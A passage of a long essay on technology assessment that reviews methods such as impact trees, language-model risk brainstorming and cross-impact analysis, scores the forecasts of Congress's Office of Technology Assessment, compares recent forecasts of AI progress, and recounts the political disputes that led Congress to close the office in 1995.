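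*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) followed up the news study by moving from harms to remedies. The researchers used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to write stories that each illustrated one of ten harms. Lay participants read three stories apiece and, for each, named up to four organizations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. After removing duplicates and ideas that were not policies, the researchers had 228 proposals. A second group of lay people rated how much they agreed with the proposals and how high a priority they were, and a language model condensed the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers.

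This is a more systematic way to produce policy options than unaided reflection, and it records who proposed what. But the researchers' choices still had a large influence. They picked the ten harms using a score that weighted severity at 0.4 and plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups at 0.2 each. Because the score adds the weighted ratings, a harm rated 1 for plausibility and 5 for everything else scores 4.2, more than a harm rated 4 on every count. One of the researchers, an expert on regulation, then replaced three of the top ten, including changes in people's job roles, with harms that seemed more open to policy.

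The researchers preferred GPT-4's stories because human writers tended to combine several harms in one story. Stories with one harm each make for a cleaner questionnaire, but they leave out the connections between harms, which people doing a technology assessment often want to understand. For example, some of the Europeans in the earlier study described money worries pushing newsrooms into using AI without checking its output, which damaged the news and left the public more divided.

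### Impact trees and lists from language models

An impact tree is a diagram of such connections. The assessor writes down one event, asks what would follow from it, and then asks the same question about each answer. The Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971, arranges the answers in rings around the event. Joseph Coates's chain from television to divorce is a single branch of such a tree.

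OTA's study of whether the United States could deregulate electric power shows why this is useful. Deregulation would probably mean building more transmission lines, which would create stronger electromagnetic fields. Blair told Statecraft that OTA began follow-up studies of what those fields might do to the environment, a question that someone considering only electricity prices would have missed.

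However, trees grow too fast. If every event has five effects, the third ring alone has 125 entries, and the diagram does not show which of them matter. A tree also cannot represent feedback loops, because its branches only point outward. For example, if firms stop hiring juniors, they will eventually run short of experienced staff, which may lead them to buy more AI.

Language models can fill in a tree quickly. But Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) say in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that a model asked for the risks of an AI system tends to give familiar ones such as privacy and bias. They tried to get less obvious answers by making a model play many roles. The program starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and asks the model in each one who else affects the system or is affected by it. It merges roles that are nearly the same and repeats the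 question until it finds no new ones or reaches a set limit.

The program then links the roles into a "small-world" network, with many links between related roles and a few longer links between separate clusters. The simulated people pass ideas along these links and propose risks. The program then ranks the risks by the network position of the role that raised them. Betweenness worked best as the measure of position. It is high for a role that connects groups that would otherwise have little contact. For a role *v*, it is the sum of σ(*s*,*t*|*v*)/σ(*s*,*t*) over all pairs of other roles *s* and *t*, where σ(*s*,*t*) is the number of shortest paths between the two and σ(*s*,*t*|*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*.

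The researchers tested this on a companion chatbot. For reference, they used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had come up with in workshops. On a five-point scale, the network's risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model, and 0.5 higher than those from other multi-agent methods. They scored no lower for plausibility or severity.

In a second trial, Zhou and colleagues divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams, each of which built a Futures Wheel. Some teams started from the practitioners' list of risks and others from the network's. The teams with the network's list found more risks overall, including more that affected society as a whole or arose from the way people interact with chatbots. The paper's abstract also reports that they found more environmental risks, which all the European story writers had missed, but the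 introduction names socioeconomic risks instead.

The trial had only eleven teams, and it could measure only how many ideas people had and of what kinds. A risk can be novel because nobody had noticed it or because it isn't real, and plausibility ratings only partly distinguish the two. So the method seems most useful at the start of an assessment, as a quick check on whether the staff have forgotten a group of people or a type of harm. Zhou and colleagues present it as a supplement to consulting the people affected.

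An office that used such lists should not rely on a company's own model alone to list the dangers of that company's next product, and could easily run a rival's model as well. It should also consider when to show the list, since people who see one at the beginning may not look far beyond it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) treats this timing as a design problem and explores it through workshops on a companion chatbot.

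### Cross-impact analysis

Trees and scenarios do not include probabilities. AI research has a similar gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that the people who build scenarios often work separately from those who quantify risks. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, combines scenarios with probabilities. The assessor lists possible events, estimates how likely each one is, and estimates how that likelihood would change if another event on the list happened. The result is a set of probabilities that the assessor can recalculate for different policies.

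Two events are enough to show how it works. Let A be the event that, within three years, employers can cheaply buy AI systems that do several days of junior office work without supervision. Let B be the event that hiring for junior office jobs falls by a quarter in the same period. Then

P(B) = P(A)P(B|A) + P(not A)P(B|not A)

where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Suppose that P(A) is 0.4, P(B|A) is 0.7 and P(B|not A) is 0.2. The probability that hiring falls is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, which is 0.28 + 0.12, or 0.40.

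Suppose Congress paid employers to take on trainees, and this cut P(B|A) to 0.3. The probability of a fall in hiring would drop to 0.12 + 0.12, or 0.24. Half of the remaining risk comes from futures in which the AI systems never arrive and hiring falls for another reason, such as a recession, which a committee focused only on AI might overlook.

The example assumes that the subsidy changes only P(B|A). It would probably protect some jobs in a recession too, and it might make employers slower to buy AI. The assessor also has to be sure that A would help to cause B. If low interest rates led firms both to buy AI and to hire more people, past data on AI purchases and hiring would understate how many jobs the AI removes.

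These numbers are invented, and those in real studies are often not much more reliable. Real studies usually get their numbers from experts, sometimes through a Delphi survey. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that tried to give experts a firmer basis for estimating probabilities, using information from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests for AI models. The researchers thought the method promising but in need of improvement, and stressed that a model's capabilities are only an indicator of risk. A test of office skills might similarly help an expert estimate P(A), but it would help little with P(B|A), which depends on how employers behave.

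Small changes in the inputs can make a policy look either valuable or pointless. In the example, the subsidy's benefit is P(A) multiplied by the reduction in P(B|A). If the experts think P(A) could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the benefit lies between 0.08 and 0.24. If they also cannot say whether the subsidy would cut P(B|A) to 0.3 or only to 0.6, the benefit could be as low as 0.02. The highest figure is 12 times the lowest, so reporting the benefit as 0.16 would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

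The problem grows with the number of events. With ten events, the assessor needs ten basic probabilities and 90 conditional ones, since each event could affect the other nine. Even these do not determine how likely three or more events are to occur together. A complete description would require 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) probabilities, and no expert has a considered opinion on so many combinations.

The technique is more useful for finding out what experts think. An expert who accepts the three original numbers but puts the chance of a fall in hiring at 0.6 has contradicted themselves, because those numbers imply 0.40. The assessor can then ask which of the four estimates they want to change. The technique can also uncover disagreements. A second expert might think the AI systems are very likely to arrive (P(A) = 0.8) but less harmful (P(B|A) = 0.45), and agree that P(B|not A) is 0.2. These estimates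 also give 0.40, so if the assessor reported only that figure, the committee would think the two experts agreed.

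## What OTA's studies foresaw and what they missed

OTA seldom gave probabilities, but its reports on computing contain many expectations specific enough to check. Three reports span the decade before the agency lost its funding. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) covers robots, computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design. A 1985 report on information technology research includes case studies of fiber optics, software engineering and artificial intelligence. *Electronic Enterprises* (1994) covers business conducted over computer networks.

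Their expectations were of three kinds: what the technology would do, how widely people would use it, and what social effects would follow.

### What the technology would do

OTA was sceptical about AI in the mid-1980s, when many companies and governments were enthusiastic. In *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a chapter of the 1984 report, it judged that a computer with the general language understanding of a five-year-old was "probably at least two decades off". Programs with such breadth arrived in the early 2020s, nearly four decades later. OTA was right, but it would also have been right if they had arrived in 2100. Because the estimate had no upper limit, a committee could conclude from it that there was some time, but not how much.

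OTA also treated versatile machine vision as a long-term research problem. It expected the systems of the 1980s to depend on tricks such as carefully arranged lighting, and they did. OTA compiled its forecast dates from existing projections and interviews with specialists, and warned that some experts would find them too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

In 1985 the most fashionable AI products were expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. That year OTA expected them to advance only incrementally over the next decade, unless researchers made fundamental breakthroughs. It also reported that American specialists thought Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, was unlikely to meet all its objectives. Both judgments held up. Japan wound the project down in the early 1990s without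 building the machines it had hoped for.

OTA did less well at identifying where progress would come from. Its short 1985 passage on machine learning covers programs that revise their own rules and procedures. A year later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential demonstration of how to train neural networks, which learn from examples without hand-written rules. Today's language models developed from that line of work. OTA had accurately described the limits of one approach, but a reader could easily have thought they applied to the whole field.

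OTA thought that new optical fiber materials carrying longer wavelengths of light might cut signal loss by a factor of 10 to 100. In the long term, cables could then cross an ocean without repeaters, the devices that regenerate a fading signal. Cable builders instead kept the ordinary glass and learned to amplify the light directly. OTA also expected large savings from sending several wavelengths down one fiber at once, which became standard practice.

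### How widely people would use it

In 1984 OTA correctly expected American manufacturers' total use of programmable automation to remain fairly limited for the rest of the decade. In 1990 American factories had around 40,000 robots and nearly 18 million workers. OTA also called factories without production workers a "remote possibility" for at least 10 to 15 years, and such factories were still rare long after that.

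OTA expected the basic tools to become widespread in the 1990s, and it was partly right. Computer-aided design and numerically controlled machine tools became ordinary equipment. Robots spread much less evenly, and car plants bought a large share of them.

OTA's biggest mistake about how technologies would be used concerned computer networks. The second chapter of *Electronic Enterprises* uses the telephone as a model for how they would spread. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but transcontinental service did not begin until 1915, and many rural areas still had no service in 1949. OTA thought the new technologies would probably spread in much the same way, with large companies adopting them first and small ones following, often because a bigger trading partner insisted.

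About half of American adults were using the internet by 2000, only six years after OTA published the report. OTA was right that access would be uneven, and rural areas waited longer for fast connections. But its comparison with the telephone was a poor guide to how fast the internet would spread, because the internet could use the wires that telephone companies had already strung to their customers.

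The same chapter warns that incompatible networks would probably be a major obstacle. This was a reasonable worry for the automated exchange of orders and invoices between companies, because the United States and Europe had adopted different standards, and both are still in use. For commerce more generally, the internet and the World Wide Web soon provided common standards that nearly everyone accepted.

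The index of *Electronic Enterprises* lists six pages for the internet and none for the Web. Its entry for MOSAIC refers to a manufacturing assistance program, not the browser that had begun to make the Web popular in 1993. An index is only a rough guide to a book's contents, but this one suggests that OTA's staff did not regard the Web as a major subject in May 1994, two months before Jeff Bezos founded Amazon.

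### What social effects would follow

OTA told Congress in 1984 that programmable automation would not cause a massive change in national employment during the 1980s. It reasoned that output, trade and the business cycle affected the number of factory jobs more than technology did. National unemployment fell from 7.5% in 1984 to 5.3% in 1989, and manufacturing employment stayed at about 18 million. These figures fit OTA's forecast, but they don't show what employment would have been without automation.

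OTA expected demand to rise for engineers, computer scientists, technicians and repairers, and to fall for machine operators, labourers and clerks. It was broadly right about the direction of these changes. It also thought that automation might worsen unemployment in regions where metalworking was concentrated, particularly around the Great Lakes and in the Middle Atlantic states. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later found that areas more exposed to robots did lose jobs. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points. But their data begin in 1990, so they support OTA's reasoning about where jobs would be lost better than its timing.

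OTA misjudged how automation would affect manufacturers' separation of administrative jobs from production jobs, a trend that may have helped to shrink the middle of the wage scale. It thought automation would probably slow the trend, because shared computer systems would bring the two kinds of work together. But companies that could send a complete design file across the factory could also send it to a contractor on another continent, and many did.

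OTA was better at anticipating how people would react to AI itself. In 1984 it warned that unmet expectations for expert systems could produce a backlash and a loss of interest in the whole field. OTA listed three American companies that sold computers designed for AI work. One of them, Lisp Machine Inc., went bankrupt in 1987, and funding for AI research soon shrank.

OTA's predictions about electronic markets were partly right. In 1994 it expected buyers and sellers to deal directly, with much less need for costly intermediaries. Many travel agents did lose their business, but online marketplaces became very large intermediaries. OTA also foresaw how this might happen. It pointed out that the first company to build a commercial network could gain a significant advantage, because later entrants might not attract enough users to cover their costs, and that this could lead to anticompetitive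 behavior. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search.

Some of OTA's most important statements about society are too vague to score. It called the potential long-term effect of automation on jobs "enormous" without giving a size or a date. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010, but economists still disagree about how much of the fall was due to machines and how much to imports. In 1994 OTA said that managers could use networks either to monitor workers and reduce their skills or to give them more skill and influence, and managers have since done both.

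### Adding up the results

The table counts the 19 expectations above that are specific enough to judge. The verdicts are rough, and another reader could reasonably change several of them or choose a different set of expectations.

| Kind of expectation | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technology would do | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| How widely people would use it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| What social effects would follow | 5 | 1 | 1 |

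OTA was most accurate about what the technology would do and least accurate about how widely people would use it. Its good score for social effects makes its predictions look more accurate than they were, because the score excludes vague statements and because OTA usually predicted only the direction of a change. Predicting that there will be fewer clerks is much easier than predicting how many there will be in a given year.

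Seven of the 13 correct expectations amount to saying that nothing dramatic would happen soon. Someone who knew little about computers but was skeptical of vendors' claims could have got those seven right. They still had some value because many well-informed people in 1984 were predicting the opposite, and Congress was funding some of their projects. But they are weak evidence that OTA could have recognized a fast change in time.

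People who praise OTA tend to cite its successes, above all its sceptical reports on missile defense. When Government Technology, a trade magazine, welcomed a later federal policy on internet commerce, it reminded readers that *Electronic Enterprises* was "another important document" on the subject. Such praise is fair but selective, since almost any long report contains some passages that came true, and *Electronic Enterprises* also contains the comparison with the telephone.

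The remedy is to list all of an organization's forecasts before scoring them, and then score every one. Nobody appears to have done this for OTA. The agency's internal review in 1993 graded the quality of its analysis but did not check whether events had confirmed it.

Another set of technology forecasts dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Richard Albright examined the list in 2002, and a panel of judges found that fewer than half of the innovations had occurred in time. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts correct in computers and communications, where the underlying components had been improving at a steady rate for decades.

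In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues analysed a larger set of several hundred published forecasts. They tested nine characteristics of a forecast and found that only two, its method and its time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

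Both studies deal almost entirely with whether and when a technology would appear, which is the kind of forecast OTA did best. They contain little about effects on society.

### Interactions between technologies

In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Richard Sclove (2010) argued that OTA generally overlooked the combined effects of seemingly unrelated technologies. An office that studies robots in one report and telecommunications in another could describe each well and still miss what people would do with both. Sclove also thought OTA made little effort to understand when one technology would trigger a cascade of further technical and social changes.

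The 1984 report partly supports Sclove. OTA analysed robots, machine tools and design software, which were obviously related, as parts of one system, and argued that manufacturers would gain most by connecting them. But the movement of production overseas depended on a much less obvious combination that included design software, cheap international communications and container shipping, along with changes in trade policy.

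OTA did consider some such connections. In the same report, it asked whether plastics and ceramics might make new metal-cutting machines obsolete, and noted that the metalworking industry had not studied the possibility systematically. It concluded that this was unlikely on a large scale, partly because ceramics would need at least two decades to displace much metalworking. In another study, on displaced workers, OTA considered trade and automation together after the House Committee on Small Business asked it to add trade.

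*Electronic Enterprises* provides the strongest evidence for Sclove. It reported that the United States would have about 57 million personal computers by 1994, and included a chart showing rapid growth in electronic mail addresses. OTA also knew that nearly every American home had a telephone line. These facts suggest that a new network service could reach tens of millions of people without anyone building a network for it. OTA instead compared the new services with the early telephone, which had none of these advantages.

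Sclove's complaint about cascades fits the same report less well. OTA described how railways and the telegraph had made large corporations possible, and argued that computer networks could reverse the process. Cheaper communication would make it easier to buy from outside suppliers, so companies would do less themselves, and the network would serve as the market. Companies did begin to contract out much more of their work. But OTA followed this chain of consequences only through business. It does not seem to have considered what would happen to newspapers once advertisers could reach customers online, and the report's index has no entry for newspapers or advertising.

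The 1985 report shows how demanding Sclove's standard can be. Modern AI combines neural networks with graphics chips developed for video games and text that people put on the Web for other reasons. OTA covered computer architecture, fiber optics and AI in separate case studies in one volume, and observed that faster parallel processors would help AI. Nobody could have expected it to add video games, or a Web that did not yet exist. A fair test is whether the ingredients were already visible, as they were in 1994 but mostly were not in 1985.

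Sclove mainly proposed involving ordinary citizens in assessments alongside experts. This might have helped with newspapers, since readers could have described how they used them. Citizens seem less likely to have uncovered the link between computer design files and overseas contractors. Sclove wrote that citizen participation would not cure everything, and he also called for new expert methods.

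### Recent forecasts of AI progress

OTA's specialists were right to doubt that AI would advance quickly in the 1980s, but more recent forecasters underestimated its progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests one year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, their central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, they forecast 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were nearly right about a test of video recognition, and slightly too optimistic about one that measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

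The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger exercise in 2022. It recruited 80 experts on various global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. In 2025 the institute compared the forecasts that had come due with what had happened. The table shows the probabilities that the superforecasters and the AI experts had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

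| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved it in July 2025.

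One surprise would prove little, because unlikely things happen, but the superforecasters' numbers made the combination of all four results very improbable. The chance of all four cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. If the results were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but they are far from independent, because one advance in language models can raise every score.

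Correcting for this by making every forecast earlier would be a mistake. Participants in the same exercise were too optimistic about climate technology, where the cost of clean hydrogen and the capacity to remove carbon dioxide from the air both improved more slowly than they expected. An assessor who had made OTA's AI forecasts earlier in 1984 would also have made them less accurate.

The AI results in the table are all about what a system can do. In another study, the institute tried to connect capabilities with consequences by asking 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but tests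 in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 model already could.

The estimate of when the capability would arrive therefore proved wrong within months, but the estimate of its effect on the risk may never be properly tested. At an annual risk of 0.3%, the chance of twenty years without such an epidemic is about 94%, and at 1.5% it is about 74%. Twenty years without one would barely help anyone choose between the two figures, although one is five times the other.

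## How Congress received the reports and why it closed the office

Members of Congress judged OTA by whether it seemed fair and whether they could use its work, and in the 1970s many doubted both. They rarely went back to check its forecasts.

### The dispute over Edward Kennedy

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, the first chairman of OTA's Board, had been among the first to argue that Congress needed its own scientific advice. He had ambitions for higher office, and some conservatives suspected that OTA would become his private group of advisers. Board members had their own aides working inside the office, which made the suspicion hard to dispel.

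In 1977 Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned as the Board's vice chair, complaining that Kennedy dominated OTA. Emilio Daddario resigned as director, a New York Times columnist accused Kennedy of taking the agency over, and appropriators cut its budget. Erica Goldman describes these events in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists essay on how to rebuild the office. Critics on the left, by contrast, called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House that was afraid of controversial subjects, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

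The Board responded by giving up its role in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, but its members still controlled what OTA studied.

Kunkle writes that many insiders saw John Gibbons's appointment as director in 1979 as OTA's last chance. That year Senator Jim Sasser, whose subcommittee handled the agency's budget, said at a hearing that he was "troubled" by OTA. Colleagues had told him that its studies were mediocre, duplicated other agencies' work and mostly ended up in a warehouse. Sasser was a Democrat, and Democrats controlled both chambers, so partisan hostility does not explain these complaints.

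### Options without recommendations

OTA's first study, on generic drugs, made recommendations. Peter Blair, the former assistant director, told Statecraft that the office probably recognized this as a mistake, and that its later assessments made no recommendations. The rule against them therefore predated Gibbons, who made it part of a wider effort to stay out of partisan fights. It was also consistent with the 1972 House debate, in which Marvin Esch, a Michigan Republican, assured members that OTA's functions would not include control "or even recommendation".

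In the best-known account of this policy, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that neutrality was OTA's best strategy for survival. An expert in the executive branch usually serves one boss and can gain by supporting what the boss already wants. OTA served dozens of committees, with rival chairs and members of both parties, and many of them could hurt it. OTA also became more careful after it had nearly lost its support, which fits Bimber's argument. But staff who believed that elected members should make the decisions would have behaved much the same, so it is hard to say how much of the neutrality was strategy.

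The policy won OTA some trust. In his farewell statement, Amo Houghton said that both supporters and opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement had cited its work. In January 1988, an Associated Press reporter wrote in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988) that the agency had won over most sceptics.

OTA's practice of listing options without recommending one also had a drawback. George Brown, a California Democrat on the Board, told Reppert that presenting every point of view was "both a strength and a weakness", and that OTA should at least be able to say which option was best. OTA's 1993 internal review gives his complaint some support, because it found that many reports hardly analysed their own options. Analysts can more easily skip comparing options when they only have to list them than when they have to pick one.

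### The missile defense paper

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, which its critics called "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it and commissioned a paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who later became secretary of defense. Carter had a high security clearance, and in October he spent three days at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, where staff briefed him on an X-ray laser. Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Democrat Paul Tsongas and Republican Larry Pressler, then asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing in April 1984.

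Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote to "serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". Many people read this as a broader claim than it was. The conclusion left open whether a partial defense, such as one protecting missile silos, might be worth building, but former congressman John Anderson cited the paper as grounds for thinking that no strategic defense could work. Still, telling Congress what should not be the basis of national policy comes very close to making a recommendation.

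On June 4 the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, saying it contained errors and reached false conclusions. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outsiders: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. All three praised the study and advised him not to withdraw it, and OTA refused the Pentagon's request.

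Warner dismissed the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defense, though he gave evidence only about Townes. He had more confidence in the paper's technical critics, who had interests of their own. One group worked for the SDI office and another for Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory. The physicist Robert Jastrow, a prominent supporter of SDI, wrote the third critique with two colleagues. In 1984 it would have been difficult to find an expert on space lasers with no opinion of the program. But Gibbons could have included one known supporter among his reviewers, and his refusal would have been more convincing if that person had agreed with it.

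The Heritage paper's complaints about procedure are stronger. OTA published Carter's study as a background paper, which did not need the Board's approval. The study cost $29,700, just $300 less than the director could spend without asking. Gibbons read long passages from it to the Senate committee the day after its release, so people understandably took it for OTA's official verdict.

OTA was also careless about security. It informally showed a draft to an Army office, which warned that the paper contained sensitive material under the jurisdiction of the Energy Department and the SDI office. OTA did not ask the SDI office for clearance, and apparently never consulted the Energy Department. A Livermore scientist complained that the paper revealed unpublished ideas. Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI would not without a request from the Board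 or one of the agencies involved. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who sat on the Board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the matter. Kunkle writes that the charge of exposing defense secrets did not hold up. OTA and the Pentagon nevertheless began drafting a standard clearance procedure, which they had lacked.

Warner accused some of OTA's staff of a political campaign against SDI, but he thought the office's quality control as a whole seemed "as careful and complete" as that of Congress's other research agencies. He wanted the Board to approve every publication and OTA to print panelists' dissents and the comments of agencies that had supplied information. These were sensible proposals, but he also wanted panels to be able to veto reports and members of Congress to nominate some of the panelists. Vetoes would have pushed OTA toward consensus, and congressional nominations would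 have restored the political control over panels that the Board had given up a few years earlier.

OTA's full assessment, published in 1985, concluded that the United States could not guarantee its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. A 1988 report warned of a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Peter Sharfman, who managed OTA's international security program, told the Associated Press that Carter's main findings had become conventional wisdom, even among the people running SDI. He was defending his own program, but he was right about the central finding, since the United States has still not built a near-perfect shield against a large nuclear attack.

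### Polygraph tests and the evidence of influence

OTA's 1983 review of polygraph testing is a good case for judging whether its work affected legislation. President Reagan had authorized federal agencies to require the tests when investigating leaks, and the Defense Department wanted to screen more of its staff. Jack Brooks, whose 1972 amendment had put Congress in full control of OTA's Board, now chaired the House Committee on Government Operations and asked OTA whether the tests worked.

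A polygraph records changes in breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. OTA reviewed existing studies of how accurately examiners interpret the results. In ten field studies of criminal investigations, examiners on average correctly identified 86% of the guilty people but judged 19% of the innocent ones deceptive. The figures varied widely between studies. OTA found some evidence that polygraphs could help to investigate a specific incident, but very little evidence that they were valid for screening large numbers of employees.

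The two uses differ because the share of accusations that are correct depends on how many of the people tested are guilty. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 people, 10 of whom are thieves. At the average rates, the test would identify about nine of the thieves and wrongly accuse about 189 honest people, so fewer than one in 20 of the accused would be guilty. If half of the 1,000 were thieves, as might be true of a group of suspects that investigators had already narrowed down, more than 80% of the accused would be guilty.

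The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 made much the same distinction. It barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants and staff, but let them test employees they reasonably suspected of involvement in a specific theft or other loss. Supporters of the ban cited OTA's review.

This is fairly good evidence of influence, because the law's distinction matched a difference OTA had found in the research. But unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against the tests for years, and many states had already restricted them. Congress also exempted government employers, although the government's own use of polygraphs had prompted the study. It also let security firms and drug companies continue some screening, which OTA's findings about accuracy do not explain.

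The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* says that OTA's reports "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. Showing that they had more influence than that would require knowing what Congress would have done without them, and members seldom record what changed their minds.

People defending the agency's budget had a reason to be less cautious. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on the Board, said in 1995 that OTA's warnings had helped save $60 billion on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body set up to subsidize substitutes for oil. That was about 2,700 times OTA's annual budget. But oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, which would have put the corporation in serious trouble even without OTA's warnings. Grassley's claim that OTA saved $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration is easier to believe, because OTA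 had studied that purchase.

Counting reports also misses some of the agency's work. Blair recalled that when Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, both sides of a committee could ask OTA's staff to model how a provision would affect a given state. A member who learned that a clause would hurt employers in that state could try to change it the same day. This help probably mattered a good deal, though its effect would be nearly impossible to trace in the final law.

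### The 1995 debate

In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, on a platform that included cutting committee staff by a third. In June 1995 Ron Packard, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on legislative branch spending, brought a bill to the floor that gave OTA no money. He said OTA had "good, solid professionals" and had done a good job, but that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO) could do the same work.

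People had made this argument since before OTA existed. In hearings on the original proposal, Lester Jayson, who ran the Research Service's predecessor, said that putting technology assessment in his agency would save on overheads. He also warned that his staff had no experience defending controversial studies in public, which became an important part of OTA's work.

Packard's own bill weakened his case because it gave no extra money to the two agencies that were supposed to take over OTA's work. According to his opening speech in the Congressional Record (1995), the bill froze the Research Service's budget and cut GAO's by 15%, as the first step toward a 25% cut over two years.

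Amo Houghton, the Board's Republican chairman, had once run the company that became Corning, a maker of fiber-optic cable. He proposed moving a smaller OTA into the Research Service with a budget of $15 million. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, told the House that the plan would cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and about a third of its spending while preserving its function.

The House voted 228 to 201 to approve Houghton's plan as a change to an amendment by Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. It then rejected Fazio's amendment as changed by 214 to 213. According to the American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), Democrats were furious because they believed that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote. House leaders agreed to set the result aside, and the next day the House passed the amendment by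 220 to 204. By a rough count of the names in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), about 30 Republicans voted for it. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA says that the amendment did not pass, but in the House it failed only in the vote that was set aside.

Packard said that this plan to save OTA would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress, which houses the Research Service, and leave a quarter of the Library's new holdings uncatalogued. The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, vigorously opposed the plan.

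The Senate Appropriations Committee also rejected the merger, because it considered the two agencies' purposes, methods and management so different that combining them would substantially harm the Research Service. Yet the committee also wanted to close OTA, which was a strange position, since agencies that different can hardly have been doing the same work. Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that the Research Service was busy answering members' requests, and that both would probably face cuts.

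Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat and a founding member of the Board, proposed giving OTA $15 million while the Librarian planned its merger with GAO and the Government Printing Office. The Senate rejected this 54 to 45 on July 20 (AIP, *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee*, 1995). House negotiators then accepted the Senate's position, and Congress set aside about $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown. OTA closed on September 29. President Clinton vetoed the funding bill four days later for reasons that had little to do with OTA, and in November he signed a replacement that also ended its funding.

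### Why OTA lost

Speaker Newt Gingrich described OTA as a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats". Other Republicans shared his view, and some still resented the missile defense reports. But several earlier critics tried to save the agency. Hatch, who had asked for an ethics review in 1984, co-sponsored the Hollings amendment. So did Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican who had warned Gibbons that year that studying such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA.

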